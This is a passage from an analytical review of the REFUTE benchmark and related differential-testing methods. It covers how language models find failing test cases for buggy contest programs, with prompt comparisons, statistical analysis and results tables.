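The demonstration in the second agent prompt is a single session with a buggy program about three chemicals and a list of reactions, each requiring certain amounts of them. The appendix omits the problem statement, but the reasoning and numbers fit the task of finding the largest total amount of the chemicals that one can store without making any reaction possible, or printing "Infinity" if there is no limit.

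The agent first works through the program's method and decides that the general idea seems correct. It is less sure whether a certain pointer always refers to the expected element while the program removes items from a sorted list. To check, it adds an assertion, a line that stops the program with an error if a stated condition is false, and then runs the program on one random input after another. The run times out after 30 seconds without any input violating the assertion. The agent therefore takes the assumption to be correct and moves on, although random inputs can't prove it.

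Next, the agent finds that a condition is missing. One can prevent a reaction by storing one unit less of a chemical than the reaction needs. The program includes this option without checking that the reaction needs any of the chemical. If it needs none, one unit less is −1, which is impossible. The agent adds a second assertion, that the required amount is above zero, and runs the program on the sample input from the problem statement. This time the assertion fails, so the program includes impossible amounts.

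But the mistake doesn't affect the program's output on the sample, which is correct. The same happens when the largest-sum program runs on the list "-3 4". After the first number, `best` is 0 when it should be −3, but the 4 then replaces it and the program correctly prints 4. An assertion would have caught the wrong intermediate value, but "-3 4" is not a failing test case.

The agent therefore needs an input where the impossible option changes the answer. It writes a corrected copy of the program that skips impossible options, then runs the copy and the original on small random inputs until their outputs differ. This is differential testing, with the agent's own repair as the second program. The search finds an input with seven reactions where the corrected copy prints 12 and the original prints 13.

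We can check the answer of 12 by hand. Three reactions each need just one chemical, which are 7 units of the first, 1 unit of the second and 7 units of the third respectively. To prevent all three, one can store at most 6, 0 and 6 units, which makes 12. Each of the other four reactions needs more of at least one chemical than is stored, so none of them can happen either. The original program's answer is therefore too high by one.

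Finally, the agent submits the seven reactions as fixed text. It has used three of its ten runs.

Besides the reply format, the demonstration teaches a strategy for finding failing test cases: the agent tests its understanding with assertions, finds a suspicious step, repairs it in a copy of the program, and runs a random search for an input on which the two programs give different outputs. This avoids part of the oracle problem, because the agent can compare the program with the repaired copy instead of solving the problem from scratch. However, the strategy depends on a correct diagnosis. If the agent "repairs" a step that was right, the programs may disagree because the copy is wrong, and the agent could submit an input that the original handles correctly. The copy also keeps any other mistakes in the original, and the search can't reveal those.

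The session goes fairly smoothly. The agent moves on after a check that finds nothing wrong, but it never makes an invalid submission or runs a random search that finds nothing. A model that gets stuck in either of these ways has only the general instructions to guide it.

### Two names for each agent

The paper uses inconsistent names for the agents. The appendix uses "Zero-Shot Agent" for the agent without a demonstration and "ReAct Agent" for the one with a demonstration. The results table lists both as ReAct agents, labeled "w/o Demo" and "w/ Demo".

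Each usage has some basis in the original ReAct paper. Both REFUTE agents alternate reasoning with actions, so the table is right in that sense. But Yao and colleagues also put one to six demonstrations in each prompt, and only one of the REFUTE agents has any.

The appendix's names, "ReAct agent" and "zero-shot agent", could easily mislead readers into attributing a difference in performance to alternating between thought and action, which both agents do. "Agent with a demonstration" and "agent without a demonstration" are clearer.

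### Which elements change together

The table shows how the four prompts differ. They all use the same role, task description and final answer format.

| Element | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Agent without a demonstration | Agent with a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples | none | three, with expert explanations | none | one full session |
| Code runs | none | none | one to ten | one to ten |
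| Corrections after an invalid input | none | none | up to five | up to five |
| Advice to submit only when certain | no | no | yes | yes |

The zero-shot prompt and the agent without a demonstration differ in all of the last three rows, so a better score for the agent could come from running code, correcting invalid inputs, the advice, or extra reasoning over several replies. The corrections alone could help DeepSeek-R1 considerably, since many of its zero-shot submissions were invalid. Testing a zero-shot prompt that allowed corrections but no code runs would show how much the corrections contribute.

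The agents with and without a demonstration have the same tool and the same limits, but the demonstration is not strictly the only difference between them, because Sinha and colleagues also reworded the rule about compulsory runs. Without the demonstration, the agent must use the tool at least once and is encouraged to use it to understand the code and verify its thoughts. With the demonstration, the agent must use the tool in its first reply, and the encouragement is removed. The two rules have nearly the same effect, because the agent has to run code before a submission ends the session. The change is probably minor compared with the addition of a whole session.

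The session also shows the model how to format its replies, use assertions, and compare a program with a repaired copy, so any of these could explain an improvement in its score. If the score fell instead, the model might have copied the strategy on programs it didn't suit, such as those whose faults appear only on inputs too large for a search through small ones to reach.

A difference in results between the few-shot prompt and the agent with a demonstration would be even harder to interpret. Both contain worked examples, but the few-shot prompt has three short ones on different problems, while the agent's prompt has a single long session, and only the agent can run code. The comparison can show which works better as a whole for a given model, which may be all a programmer choosing a prompt needs to know.

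Yao and colleagues used a more controlled method. They wrote a set of full sessions and made the other prompts by deleting parts of them. One prompt kept only the actions and observations, and another kept only the thoughts, which made it an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. Because the examples were otherwise the same, a difference in score was easier to trace to the deleted part. Researchers could vary the REFUTE agent's prompt in the same way, by removing only the corrections or by rewriting the chemicals session so that the agent finds the seven reactions without comparing two programs.

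## The four prompts compared on 324 incorrect programs

Every model that Sinha and colleagues tested on REFUTE failed on more than 90% of the buggy programs, whichever of the four prompts it was given. The models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and later models do much better on similar tasks. The way the benchmark selects its programs also lowers the scores considerably.

### Choosing the programs

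Sinha and colleagues started from 647 problems set in Codeforces contests between January 2024 and January 2025. Dropping the 152 that allowed several outputs or involved interaction with a grader left 495. They then dropped 92 problems rated below 1200, because wrong programs for easy problems are more likely to contain trivial coding slips than mistakes in reasoning. For each of the remaining 403 problems they chose one submission that Codeforces had marked as giving a wrong answer, using this score to set priorities:

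score(s) = 10,000 × h(s) + t(s) + 10 × b(s)

Here h(s) is 1 if submission s passed every test designed by the problem's authors but someone hacked it after the contest, and 0 otherwise. t(s) is the number of tests s passed before giving a wrong answer, and b(s) is 1 if the programmer has a rating of at least 2000. For example, a wrong program that passed 40 tests scores 40, while one that passed 33 tests scores 43 if its programmer is rated 2100, so the second ranks higher. A third program that passed 30 tests and was then hacked scores at least 10,030 and ranks above both. In practice, a hacked program always ranks first, and the other two terms only determine the order of the rest.

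Sinha and colleagues then applied two more filters to the 403 programs. The first removed programs that random tests could catch. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking the problem statement without the buggy program, asked for a random input generator, and ran it for up to a minute. In 58 cases it produced an input on which the buggy program failed. The second filter removed 21 programs whose programmers had deliberately inserted code that gives a wrong output only when some unlikely constant appears in the input, perhaps as bait for hackers. A human expert found these by reading the submissions. That left 324 programs by 304 programmers.

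Most of these choices make the benchmark harder. The last two filters removed 79 programs that a model could have broken by luck or by noticing a strange constant in the code. With the zero-shot prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini broke 28 of the remaining 324 programs (8.6%). Without the filters, it could have scored at most 107 out of 403 (26.6%), by breaking all 79 removed programs too. Prioritizing hacked and nearly correct programs may have had a larger effect, but measuring that would require running the same models on randomly chosen wrong submissions to the same problems.

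The random-test filter may also have put Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking at a disadvantage. It wrote the test generators and was also one of the five models evaluated, but the evaluation set excluded every program that had failed a test from those generators. It came last with all four prompts, though the filter is unlikely to be the main reason because it removed only 14% of the programs.

### The scores

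The table gives the share of the 324 programs for which each model found a failing test case. The numbers in brackets are counts of programs, calculated from the published percentages. "High" is o3-mini's highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Agent without a demonstration | Agent with a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 8.6% (28) | 8.9% (29) | 6.8% (22) | 8.6% (28) |
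| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.8% (19) | 5.2% (17) | 8.6% (28) | 6.5% (21) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.6% (15) | 3.7% (12) | not reported | 3.0% (10) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.4% (8) | 2.7% (9) | 3.7% (12) | 3.1% (10) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.9% (3) | 2.1% (7) | 1.8% (6) | 2.5% (8) |

It is tempting to read a story into each row. DeepSeek-R1 seems to gain from running code and then lose some of the gain when it sees a demonstration, while o3-mini does the reverse. But the counts are small. If we treat the 324 programs as a sample of those that the same procedure could have picked, a score of 28 out of 324 has a 95% margin of about 3 points either way:

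1.96 × √(0.086 × 0.914 / 324) ≈ 0.031

The margin on a difference between two such scores is wider, at about 4 points. The largest gap in any row is DeepSeek-R1's, between 17 programs with the few-shot prompt and 28 as an agent without a demonstration, a difference of 3.4 points with a margin of 3.9. None of the table's 27 comparisons between two prompts for the same model exceeds its margin, though one or two should by chance even if the prompts made no difference.

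Across the four models that have a score for every prompt, zero-shot succeeded 58 times, few-shot 62, the agent without a demonstration 68 and the agent with one 67, each out of 1,296 attempts. The agent prompts, which let the models run code but also differ in other ways, therefore led to about ten more successes than zero-shot. Adding the demonstration to the agent prompt did not increase the total, as its apparent effects on R1 and o3-mini were in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out.

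The choice of model made a clearer difference. With the zero-shot prompt, the gap between o3-mini's 28 successes and Gemini's 3 is far outside the margin, and the gap between R1's 19 and V3's 8 is just outside it. The difference between o3-mini and R1 is too small to tell which is better.

Sinha, Goel and colleagues put it more strongly in a 2025 workshop poster on the same experiments: "Early reasoners do not benefit from tool-use". The data are compatible with that, but also with a useful benefit. For R1, the 95% interval for the gain from using the agent without a demonstration instead of the zero-shot prompt is about −1 to +7 points, and a 7-point gain would more than double R1's zero-shot score.

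### What paired results would add

Both scores come from the same 324 programs, but the margins above treat them as if they came from separate sets. A list of which programs each prompt broke would allow a more sensitive test. This test would count only the programs that exactly one prompt broke, because those that both or neither broke don't show which prompt is better. If the prompts were equally good, each counted program would be equally likely to have been broken by either one.

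R1 broke 19 programs with the zero-shot prompt and 28 as an agent without a demonstration. Whether this difference is statistically significant depends on how many programs R1 broke with both prompts, which the published percentages don't show. If the agent broke all 19 of the zero-shot programs and nine more, the programs broken with only one prompt split nine to none. A split that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 0.4% of the time if the prompts were equally effective. If the two sets had no program in common, the split would be 28 to 19, and one at least that uneven would occur about 24% of the time. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if the agent also broke at least 15 of the 19 zero-shot programs.

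Repeated runs would help too, since a model may break a program on one attempt and miss it on the next, and a single run per prompt can't separate this variation from an effect of the prompt. Using more programs would also help, but an unpaired comparison would need around 1,400, over four times as many as REFUTE has, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 5.8% and 8.6%.

### Invalid answers

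The drop in invalid answers with the agent prompts is too large to be noise. R1's invalid answers fell from 45 with the zero-shot prompt to none as an agent, and V3's fell from 36 to none. Running code and resubmitting after an error could each explain this.

Fixing the invalid answers would explain only about a third of R1's nine-program gain as an agent, assuming those inputs would have exposed faults as often as the valid ones. Of R1's 279 valid zero-shot inputs, 19 (6.8%) exposed the fault. At that rate, the 45 invalid ones would have added three successes. The same calculation for V3 adds one success, out of a gain of four. These estimates may be too low, because an input that exceeds a limit may come from an attempt to test extreme values, where faults are more common.

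R1 failed on 305 programs with the zero-shot prompt. In 260 of those failures, it supplied a valid input that the buggy program handled correctly. Its main difficulty was finding the fault or an input that reached it.

### Is finding a failure harder than solving the problem?

Sinha and colleagues argue that checking an answer can be harder for models than producing one, contrary to the usual assumption. They estimate that o3-mini could solve 48.7% of REFUTE's problems from scratch and R1 44.0%, several times the share of buggy programs for which either could find a failing test case. If they are right, plans to have models improve by checking their own work are less likely to succeed.

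The solving rates are estimates, though, and don't come from attempts at the problems. Sinha and colleagues took each model's reported Codeforces rating, used the Elo formula to estimate its chance of solving each problem, and averaged those chances. Their February 2025 preprint prints 4000 in the formula where the standard value is 400, which looks like a misprint. With 4000, V3 would have at least a 20% chance on every problem, including those rated 3500, so its average could not be the 10.8% in the paper. Claude, rated 717, would have at least about a 17% chance, so its average could not be 6.6% either. Using 400 gives much closer results, though it doesn't match Claude's figure exactly, since it gives Claude at most a 5.8% chance on a problem rated 1200 or above.

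The ratings themselves are a bigger worry. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, had models attempt problems from recent contests without external tools, and computed ratings by comparing the results with those of human contestants. All four models for which REFUTE has a solving estimate came out lower than their reported ratings, in some cases by hundreds of points:

| Model | Reported rating | Measured rating | Solving estimate from reported rating | Rough estimate from measured rating | Best REFUTE score with the four prompts |
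|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2130 | 1777 | 48.7% | 35% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2029 | 1442 | 44.0% | 22% | 8.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 717 | 617 | 6.6% | at most 3.4% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1134 | 557 | 10.8% | at most 2.4% | 3.7% |

The rough estimates for o3-mini and R1 come from drawing a straight line between the published pairs for V3 (1134, 10.8%) and R1 (2029, 44.0%) and reading off the values at the measured ratings. They are probably a little high, because the curve should flatten towards the low end. The limits for Claude and V3 are their chances, under the Elo formula, of solving a problem rated 1200, the easiest in REFUTE. Zheng and colleagues don't give the reasoning setting for o3-mini, so the model may rate above 1777 at the high setting.

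The gap between writing correct programs and breaking incorrect ones shrinks for o3-mini and R1 but remains. It disappears for the other two models, which were if anything better at breaking incorrect programs. The claim therefore depends on two reasoning models that had become much better at solving contest problems without improving as much on REFUTE.

Even for those two, the rates aren't quite comparable. Sinha and colleagues kept any suitable problem rated 1200 or higher, but for each one they looked for a wrong program that was especially hard to break. It would be fairer to compare the solving rate with the success rate on ordinary wrong submissions. Codeforces contestants may also resubmit after a failed attempt, so a rating reflects a more forgiving rule than REFUTE's single valid submission. And two averages can't show whether a model missed the faults in programs for problems it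 could solve. To test that, the same model would have to attempt all 324 problems, and its failing test cases would have to be checked for the ones it solved. The closest experiment in the paper gives the model the reference solution, which made little difference to most scores.

The claim has some indirect support. Sinha and colleagues found that none of three factors (the problem's rating, the programmer's rating and the number of tests the buggy program had passed) distinguished the programs that models broke from the ones they didn't. On hacked programs, which had passed the problem authors' own tests, the success rate was 4%, give or take 1 point, close to the average of 4.7% over all the scores in the first table. Hacked programs therefore seem to have been about as hard for these models as the rest.

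With so few successes, only a strong pattern would be detectable. If a model broke 18 of the 162 programs for easier problems and 10 of the 162 for harder ones, the difference could still be due to chance. The selection had also removed much of the variety by favouring expert programmers and programs that passed many tests. But solving rates fall steeply with difficulty. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, o3-mini solved 77.5% of the problems rated up to 2000, 16.9% of those rated between 2000 and 3000, and none rated higher. If breaking a program depended mainly on being able to solve its problem, o3-mini's 28 successes should have been concentrated heavily enough among the easier problems for the pattern to be detectable.

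It is harder to say what else it depends on. Zheng and colleagues found that models did best on problems that can be solved with well-known templates, and that all of them were notably weak at identifying and handling edge cases. This may be part of the answer, because a model can often write a correct program by following a standard method, but to break a nearly correct one it has to find the unusual case that somebody else overlooked.

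### Later models

The workshop version by Sinha and colleagues repeats the main comparison, under 9% against up to 48%. The poster adds one newer model, Claude 3.7, which scored 8.0% when prompted and 7.5% as an agent, or about 26 and 24 programs. It also lists o3-mini at 9.3% when prompted, one program more than the paper's best figure of 8.9%. For the other models that appear in both the poster and the paper, the poster uses the better of the paper's zero-shot and few-shot scores, which slightly overstates a model's performance because the scores are noisy.

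A 2026 model may well have been trained on the problems behind the original 324 programs, their published solutions and discussion of them, so anyone who tests one on these programs will have to allow for that. Sinha and colleagues planned to keep adding problems from new contests for this reason.

The closest evidence on recent models comes from the 1,046 hacked programs, from another contest site, that Deng and colleagues used. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 broke about two-thirds of them, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, from 2025, broke 20.1%. These programs are different from REFUTE's and were chosen differently, so the gap from REFUTE's 4% doesn't measure progress. Still, a score of two-thirds on similar programs makes it unsafe to use REFUTE's figures to describe what models can do now.

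Tools also appear to help more than they did before. On all of Deng and colleagues' roughly 2,100 wrong programs, being able to run code raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 16.1% to 40.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 31.3% to 57.8%. These gains are far too large to be due to chance. They also can't come from correcting invalid submissions, which complicated the REFUTE comparison, because these agents submitted only once and got no feedback from the validator.

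## Prompts that use a second program to search for a disagreement

A model that can run code still has to work out which outputs are wrong. It can do this by writing a second program for the same problem, running both programs on many inputs, and looking for an input on which they disagree. This method, called differential testing, is much older than language models. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that testers have used it on compilers and database systems, and describes its two weaknesses. A disagreement proves only that at least one of the programs is wrong, and random inputs tend to run the same common parts of the code and miss faults in parts that rarely run.

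### The search, step by step

Write B for the buggy program, S for the second program and G for the input generator.

1. The model reads the problem statement, and usually B, and writes G and S.
2. Software runs G to get an input x.
3. It runs B and S on x.
4. If B(x) ≠ S(x), it submits x and stops. Otherwise it goes back to step 2, until time runs out.

Unlike a contest solution, S can be slow, so it can simply try every possibility. Programmers call this brute force. For the largest-sum problem, it takes a few lines:

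```
numbers = list(map(int, input().split()))
n = len(numbers)
print(max(sum(numbers[i:j])
          for i in range(n)
          for j in range(i + 1, n + 1)))
```

This program adds up every run and prints the largest sum. It keeps no running maximum, so it can't repeat the mistake of starting one at 0. The generator can be just as short:

```
import random
n = random.randint(1, 4)
print(*[random.randint(-5, 5) for _ in range(n)])
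```

A search might go like this:

| Try | Input | Buggy program | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "4 -2 1" | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | "-5 3 3" | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | "-4 -2" | 0 | −2 |

The third input becomes the failing test case. About one in five of this generator's lists contain only negative numbers, so ten tries find the fault 89% of the time and a hundred almost always do. This works even if nobody suspects that negative numbers are the problem. But a generator that always printed 100 numbers between −1000 and 1000 would practically never find the fault.

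Small inputs also keep the brute-force program fast, but a search limited to them can miss faults that appear only on large inputs. In the earlier example of integer overflow, the shortest failing test case had 21,475 numbers. The brute-force program would need about 1.7 trillion additions to check that list, far too many for a search that lasts a minute or two.

### When the second program is wrong

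Suppose the model overlooks the word "consecutive" and writes a second program that finds the largest sum of any selection of numbers. On "4 -2 1", this program picks 4 and 1 and prints 5. The buggy program prints 4, which is correct. The search stops at its first try and submits a false counterexample, meaning an input that the buggy program handles correctly.

If the second program instead starts its own maximum at 0, both programs return the same output for every list, so the search finds nothing. This also wastes an attempt, but it doesn't mislead anyone about the program.

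Stopping at the first disagreement turns the search into a race between two faults. Suppose a random input exposes the buggy program's fault with probability p and the second program's fault with probability q, and never exposes both. The first disagreement is then a real failing test case with probability

p / (p + q).

If p is 1/5 and q is 1/100, this is 95%. If the buggy program fails on only one input in 100,000 and q is still 1/100, it falls to 0.1%. A second program that is good enough to find ordinary bugs can therefore be useless for finding rare ones.

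### Differential Prompting

Li, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Nuances are the Key*, introduced an early form of the method, Differential Prompting, and tested it on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The model received only a program, with its comments removed and no problem statement, and nobody told it whether the program had a bug. The method has three stages:

1. The model describes what the program is meant to do.
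2. From this description alone, it writes two new versions of the program.
3. It writes a varied set of test inputs, and software runs all three programs on them. If the two new versions agree with each other but not with the original, their shared output becomes the expected output of a failing test case.

When Li and colleagues asked the model directly for a bug-free version, only 6.8% of the results avoided the original fault, largely because the model usually replied that it saw no bug. When the model first described the program and then wrote a version from that description, 74.6% avoided it. This worked because the model tends to overlook small mistakes, so it described what the programmer had intended and left out the mistake. The descriptions were right in 364 of 400 cases.

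The main evaluation used QuixBugs, a set of 40 short Python programs that implement standard algorithms such as quicksort, each with one bug. Over ten runs per program, Differential Prompting produced a correct failing test case in 75.0% of runs, compared with 28.8% when the model was asked for one directly and 7.5% for Pynguin, a conventional test generator. A test case counted as correct only if both its input and its expected output were right. On the corrected versions of the 40 programs, Differential Prompting wrongly reported a failure for two, while direct prompting did so for all 40.

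For one of those two programs, which finds the longest run of characters that two strings share, the model's description often left out that the characters must be consecutive. Both new versions then solved the wrong problem and agreed on the wrong answer. Requiring two programs to agree gives little protection when both come from the same misreading. When Li and colleagues supplied the documented description instead, the number of versions without the original fault rose from 2 of 20 to all 20.

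Other failures came from the inputs. A buggy depth-first search, a way of exploring a network, fails only when the network contains a loop. The model didn't always include one, and the method found this fault in only three of ten runs.

QuixBugs dates from 2017, so the model may have seen it in training. To check, Li and colleagues added seven buggy programs from a Codeforces contest for beginners held in November 2022, after the model's training data ended. The 66.7% success rate on Codeforces programs in the abstract covers only the three easiest (20 successes in 30 runs). Over all seven, the rate was 41.0%, compared with 7.0% for direct prompting. That leaves about nine successes in 40 runs on the four harder programs. *Mokav* (Etemadi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from a much larger test of Differential Prompting, which found an input that made the two programs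 give different outputs for 37.3% of 1,535 pairs of differing Codeforces programs.

### TrickCatcher

Many programs that need testing have already passed some tests, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed TrickCatcher for these programs in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs*. In one of their examples, the program should check whether three numbers are 5, 5 and 7 in some order, but it checks only whether they add up to 17. It passes all four existing tests and wrongly accepts 5, 4 and 8.

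TrickCatcher first gives the model the problem statement and the program, and asks it to repair any bug it finds and return the complete code. TrickCatcher repeats this request to get up to ten variants and discards those that fail the existing tests. Starting from a nearly correct program should make it easier to get good variants on hard problems, where a model writing from scratch often fails.

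Next, the model writes an input generator, given the problem statement and a few examples of how to use a library for producing test data. Liu and colleagues chose a generator because 40.10% of inputs were invalid when the model wrote them directly.

In its last stage, TrickCatcher compares the variants' outputs with the original program's and ignores every variant that agrees with the original. If any variants disagree, their most common output becomes the expected output. Differential testing normally treats the majority output as correct, but that is unreliable here because variants made from a buggy program often keep its bug.

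Suppose three of four variants of the largest-sum program still start `best` at 0, and the fourth starts it at the first number in the list. On "-3 -1", the original and the three variants print 0, and the fourth prints −1. A majority vote would choose 0. TrickCatcher takes −1 as the expected output and reports a correct failing test case. But if the fourth variant had printed a wrong answer because of a new mistake, TrickCatcher would have taken that as the expected output too.

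Liu and colleagues tested the method with a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 on two datasets. TrickyBugs contains 251 C++ and 115 Python contest programs written by people. They took another 151 Python programs, written by models, from EvalPlus. They measured precision, the share of reported failures that were real, and recall, the number of real failures reported divided by that number plus the misses. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. The table compares TrickCatcher with direct prompting and with a version of Differential Prompting that reads the real problem statement, using ten variants for each of the last two methods.

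| Programs | Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrickyBugs, C++ | Direct prompting | 3.8% | 6.3% | 4.3% |
| | Differential Prompting | 15.5% | 60.8% | 24.7% |
| | TrickCatcher | 29.4% | 69.6% | 41.3% |
| TrickyBugs, Python | Direct prompting | 3.8% | 8.9% | 5.3% |
| | Differential Prompting | 23.2% | 70.3% | 34.9% |
| | TrickCatcher | 29.1% | 77.8% | 42.4% |
| EvalPlus | Direct prompting | 1.2% | 8.3% | 2.1% |
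| | Differential Prompting | 22.3% | 90.4% | 35.8% |
| | TrickCatcher | 37.1% | 83.1% | 51.3% |

With DeepSeek-V3 in place of GPT-3.5, TrickCatcher's F1 on EvalPlus rose to 59.2%.

All these programs have bugs, so the precision figures leave out the false alarms that a tester would get on correct programs. Liu and colleagues measured those on the correct EvalPlus solutions. With ten variants, TrickCatcher averaged 5.0 false alarms, compared with 28.0 for Differential Prompting and 31.3 for direct prompting. Invalid inputs, which TrickCatcher's generator eliminated, caused 26.3 of Differential Prompting's 28.0. Wrong expected outputs caused the other 1.7, and all 5.0 of TrickCatcher's. Adding variants gave TrickCatcher more false alarms, since each is another chance for a mistaken one to disagree, but made the majority vote more reliable.

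An experiment that swapped the parts in and out on the C++ programs also suggests that the generator is the most valuable part. With ten variants, using a generator instead of directly written inputs raised precision from 47% to 70% and recall from 25% to 29%. Trusting the variants that disagree, instead of the majority, raised precision from 48% to 59% and recall from 16% to 22%. Compared with variants written from the problem statement and filtered in the same way, variants made from the buggy program raised recall from 26% to 29% but lowered precision from 76% to 70%.

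A variant with bugs can still be useful if it gives the right output on an input where the original program fails. Of the variants that supplied the right expected output for at least one real failure, 23.2% on TrickyBugs and 15.0% on EvalPlus had bugs of their own.

To compare TrickCatcher with their own system, HARDTESTGEN, He and colleagues adapted it to write general tests for contest problems and used the tests to judge 209 model-written programs. HARDTESTGEN had higher precision and recall, which they credit to its validator and its more varied tests. However, TrickCatcher was designed to look for a fault in a particular program, and the adaptation gave it a correct program to start from, so it had no fault to find.

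### Random search on REFUTE

Sinha and colleagues noticed that models rarely tried random search on their own, though human programmers often do. In a prompt called RandSearch, they therefore told the model to write a brute-force solution and a random input generator. Software then runs the search for one or two minutes (the paper gives both figures).

RandSearch did not raise the scores. With it, OpenAI's o3-mini broke 27 of the 324 programs (8.3%), about the same as with the four main prompts. DeepSeek-R1 broke 13 (4.0%), fewer than the 19 it broke with the zero-shot prompt, though chance could explain that difference. It broke more than twice as many, 28, as an agent without a demonstration.

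Errors in the second program were the main problem. On average, 35% of samples ended in a false counterexample, and wrong brute-force code caused 86% of those. So about 30% of all samples failed because the second program was wrong, several times as many as succeeded. Writing a slow solution is easier than writing a fast one, but the model still has to understand the problem correctly. The problem is worse on REFUTE because its buggy programs tend to fail only on rare inputs, so the search is more likely to reach an error in the second program first.

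However, with RandSearch, o3-mini broke about 19 programs (6% of the set) that it had missed with its other prompts. These were most of its 27 successes with RandSearch, so a programmer could reasonably try both approaches. Some of the 19 may be due to luck, since rerunning one of the other prompts would probably have broken some new programs too. Running the zero-shot prompt a second time would show how many new programs a rerun breaks.

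A related experiment shows the same split between finding a good input and judging the output. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HarnessLLM*, asked models to write a test harness, which consists of input generators and a function that checks the program's output. The checker can run a brute-force solution but doesn't have to. In one example, a problem much like the largest-sum problem, the generator prints lists of negative numbers and the checker requires the output to be the largest number in the list. That rule is right for those lists, and the model can write it without solving the problem for other lists.

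One study compared harnesses with ordinary tests, in which the model writes an input and its expected output, on buggy Codeforces solutions written by Qwen3-14B. It tested Qwen3-32B without further training and the much smaller Qwen3-4B after training that rewarded tests that the buggy program failed and a correct one passed.

| Tester and type of test | At least one input exposes the bug | A correct program fails the test | Test correctly exposes the bug |
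|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, input and output | 43.2% | 20.1% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, harness | 61.6% | 36.3% | 32.3% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, input and output | 53.0% | 36.2% | 32.4% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, harness | 67.3% | 26.8% | 37.9% |

Without training, the harness found many more inputs that exposed a bug than ordinary answers did, but its tests also rejected more correct programs, which removed almost all of the advantage. Both increases are probably due partly to the number of tests, since Qwen3-32B wrote five in each harness and only one in each ordinary answer. After training, the small model's harnesses rejected fewer correct programs and performed better overall than its ordinary tests. Training required a correct solution for every problem, but the finished tester can be used without one.

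### Why the correct solution helped so little

Sinha and colleagues ran two further experiments that supplied the correct solution. In the oracle version of RandSearch, the search compares the buggy program with the reference solution instead of the model's brute force. DeepSeek-V3 broke 49 programs (15.1%) this way, compared with at most 12 with any of the four main prompts. R1 broke 32 (9.9%), up from 13 with its own brute force. Both gains are too large to attribute to chance.

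In the other experiment, a plain prompt showed the model the reference solution alongside the buggy program. This made no detectable difference compared with the zero-shot prompt. With the reference solution, o3-mini found failing tests for 30 programs (9.3%), compared with 28 for zero-shot, and R1 found them for 15 (4.6%), compared with 19. R1 found failing tests for about twice as many programs when software ran the reference solution as when R1 read it.

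One reason is that the models' main difficulty was finding an input that exposes the bug, rather than working out the correct output. In most of R1's zero-shot failures, it had submitted a valid input that the buggy program handled correctly. With a correct program, the model can determine the right output for any input it thinks of, but it still has to find the right input. The reference solution may also use a completely different method from the buggy program, so comparing them line by line won't reveal the fault. The oracle search avoids this comparison by trying large numbers of inputs and checking each one.

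Even so, the oracle search failed to break about 85% of the programs with V3 and 90% with R1. Since the second program in that search is always correct, the remaining obstacle is the generator, which has to print the rare inputs that expose the fault. Better models should write fewer wrong brute-force programs, but that alone wouldn't remove this obstacle. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* addresses it by training a model specifically to write generators. The model receives a problem and two candidate solutions, can run both as it works, and has to write a generator that prints an input on which their outputs differ.

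Putting the reference solution in the prompt was meant to test whether models would find failing test cases for more programs if they could solve the problems. The results suggest that they would not, but the test is imperfect because a model that has solved a problem itself may understand the difficult cases better than one that was given the code.

Models have done much better with two programs in other setups. Mokav found an input on which the two programs disagree for 81.7% of 1,535 pairs, compared with 37.3% for Differential Prompting on the same pairs. It shows the model both programs and an input on which they agree, and points out a variable that takes a value in one program that it never takes in the other. If the programs agree on all of the model's new inputs, Mokav runs them on one of those inputs, reports the result and asks again. By default it requests ten inputs at a time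 for up to ten rounds, so the model gets far more chances than REFUTE allows.

The pairs were also easier, because Etemadi and colleagues looked for similar programs. Their example is a pair of submissions by one contestant, where one prints "SIGMENT" instead of "SEGMENT". The fault is visible when the two are compared, so the only task left is to find an input that reaches that line. The results don't show how much of the gap between 81.7% and REFUTE's 9.3% comes from the easier pairs rather than the feedback and extra tries.

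### The effect of removing programs that random tests could break

REFUTE's selection of programs put random search at a particular disadvantage because it removed the 58 programs that random tests broke within a minute. That filter is nearly the same procedure as the oracle version of RandSearch.

Suppose such a filter tries 100 random inputs a second for a minute, or 6,000 in total. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 has only about a 0.2% chance of passing them all. One that fails on one in 100,000 has about a 94% chance, and another minute with the same generator would expose the bug only about 6% of the time. To do better, a model has to write a different generator, perhaps by reading the buggy code and targeting a part that looks suspicious. V3's 49 successes suggest that this is often possible.

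If V3's oracle search had also broken all 58 removed programs, V3 would have scored 107 out of 382 (28%) on the combined set, compared with 15.1% without them. The other prompts would have gained from those programs too, but probably less, because the filter removed programs that were easy to break by random search.

The filter hurts the ordinary version of RandSearch, which uses the model's own brute force, in a second way. It leaves programs with a small p, so the first disagreement is more likely to come from a mistake in the brute force. The same brute-force code would produce fewer false counterexamples on ordinary buggy programs, which fail more often. REFUTE's scores therefore probably understate how useful random search is for everyday debugging, compared with asking a model to reason its way to a failing test case.

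## Language models compared with human experts

A score of 9% on REFUTE could mean that language models are bad at finding failing test cases, or that the programs are so hard to break that people would do no better. Two studies from 2025 tested people and models on the same task, using other collections of buggy programs. People found a failing test case for 82% to 93% of the programs, while the best models of the time found one for 44% to 67%.

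### Two experts and nineteen models

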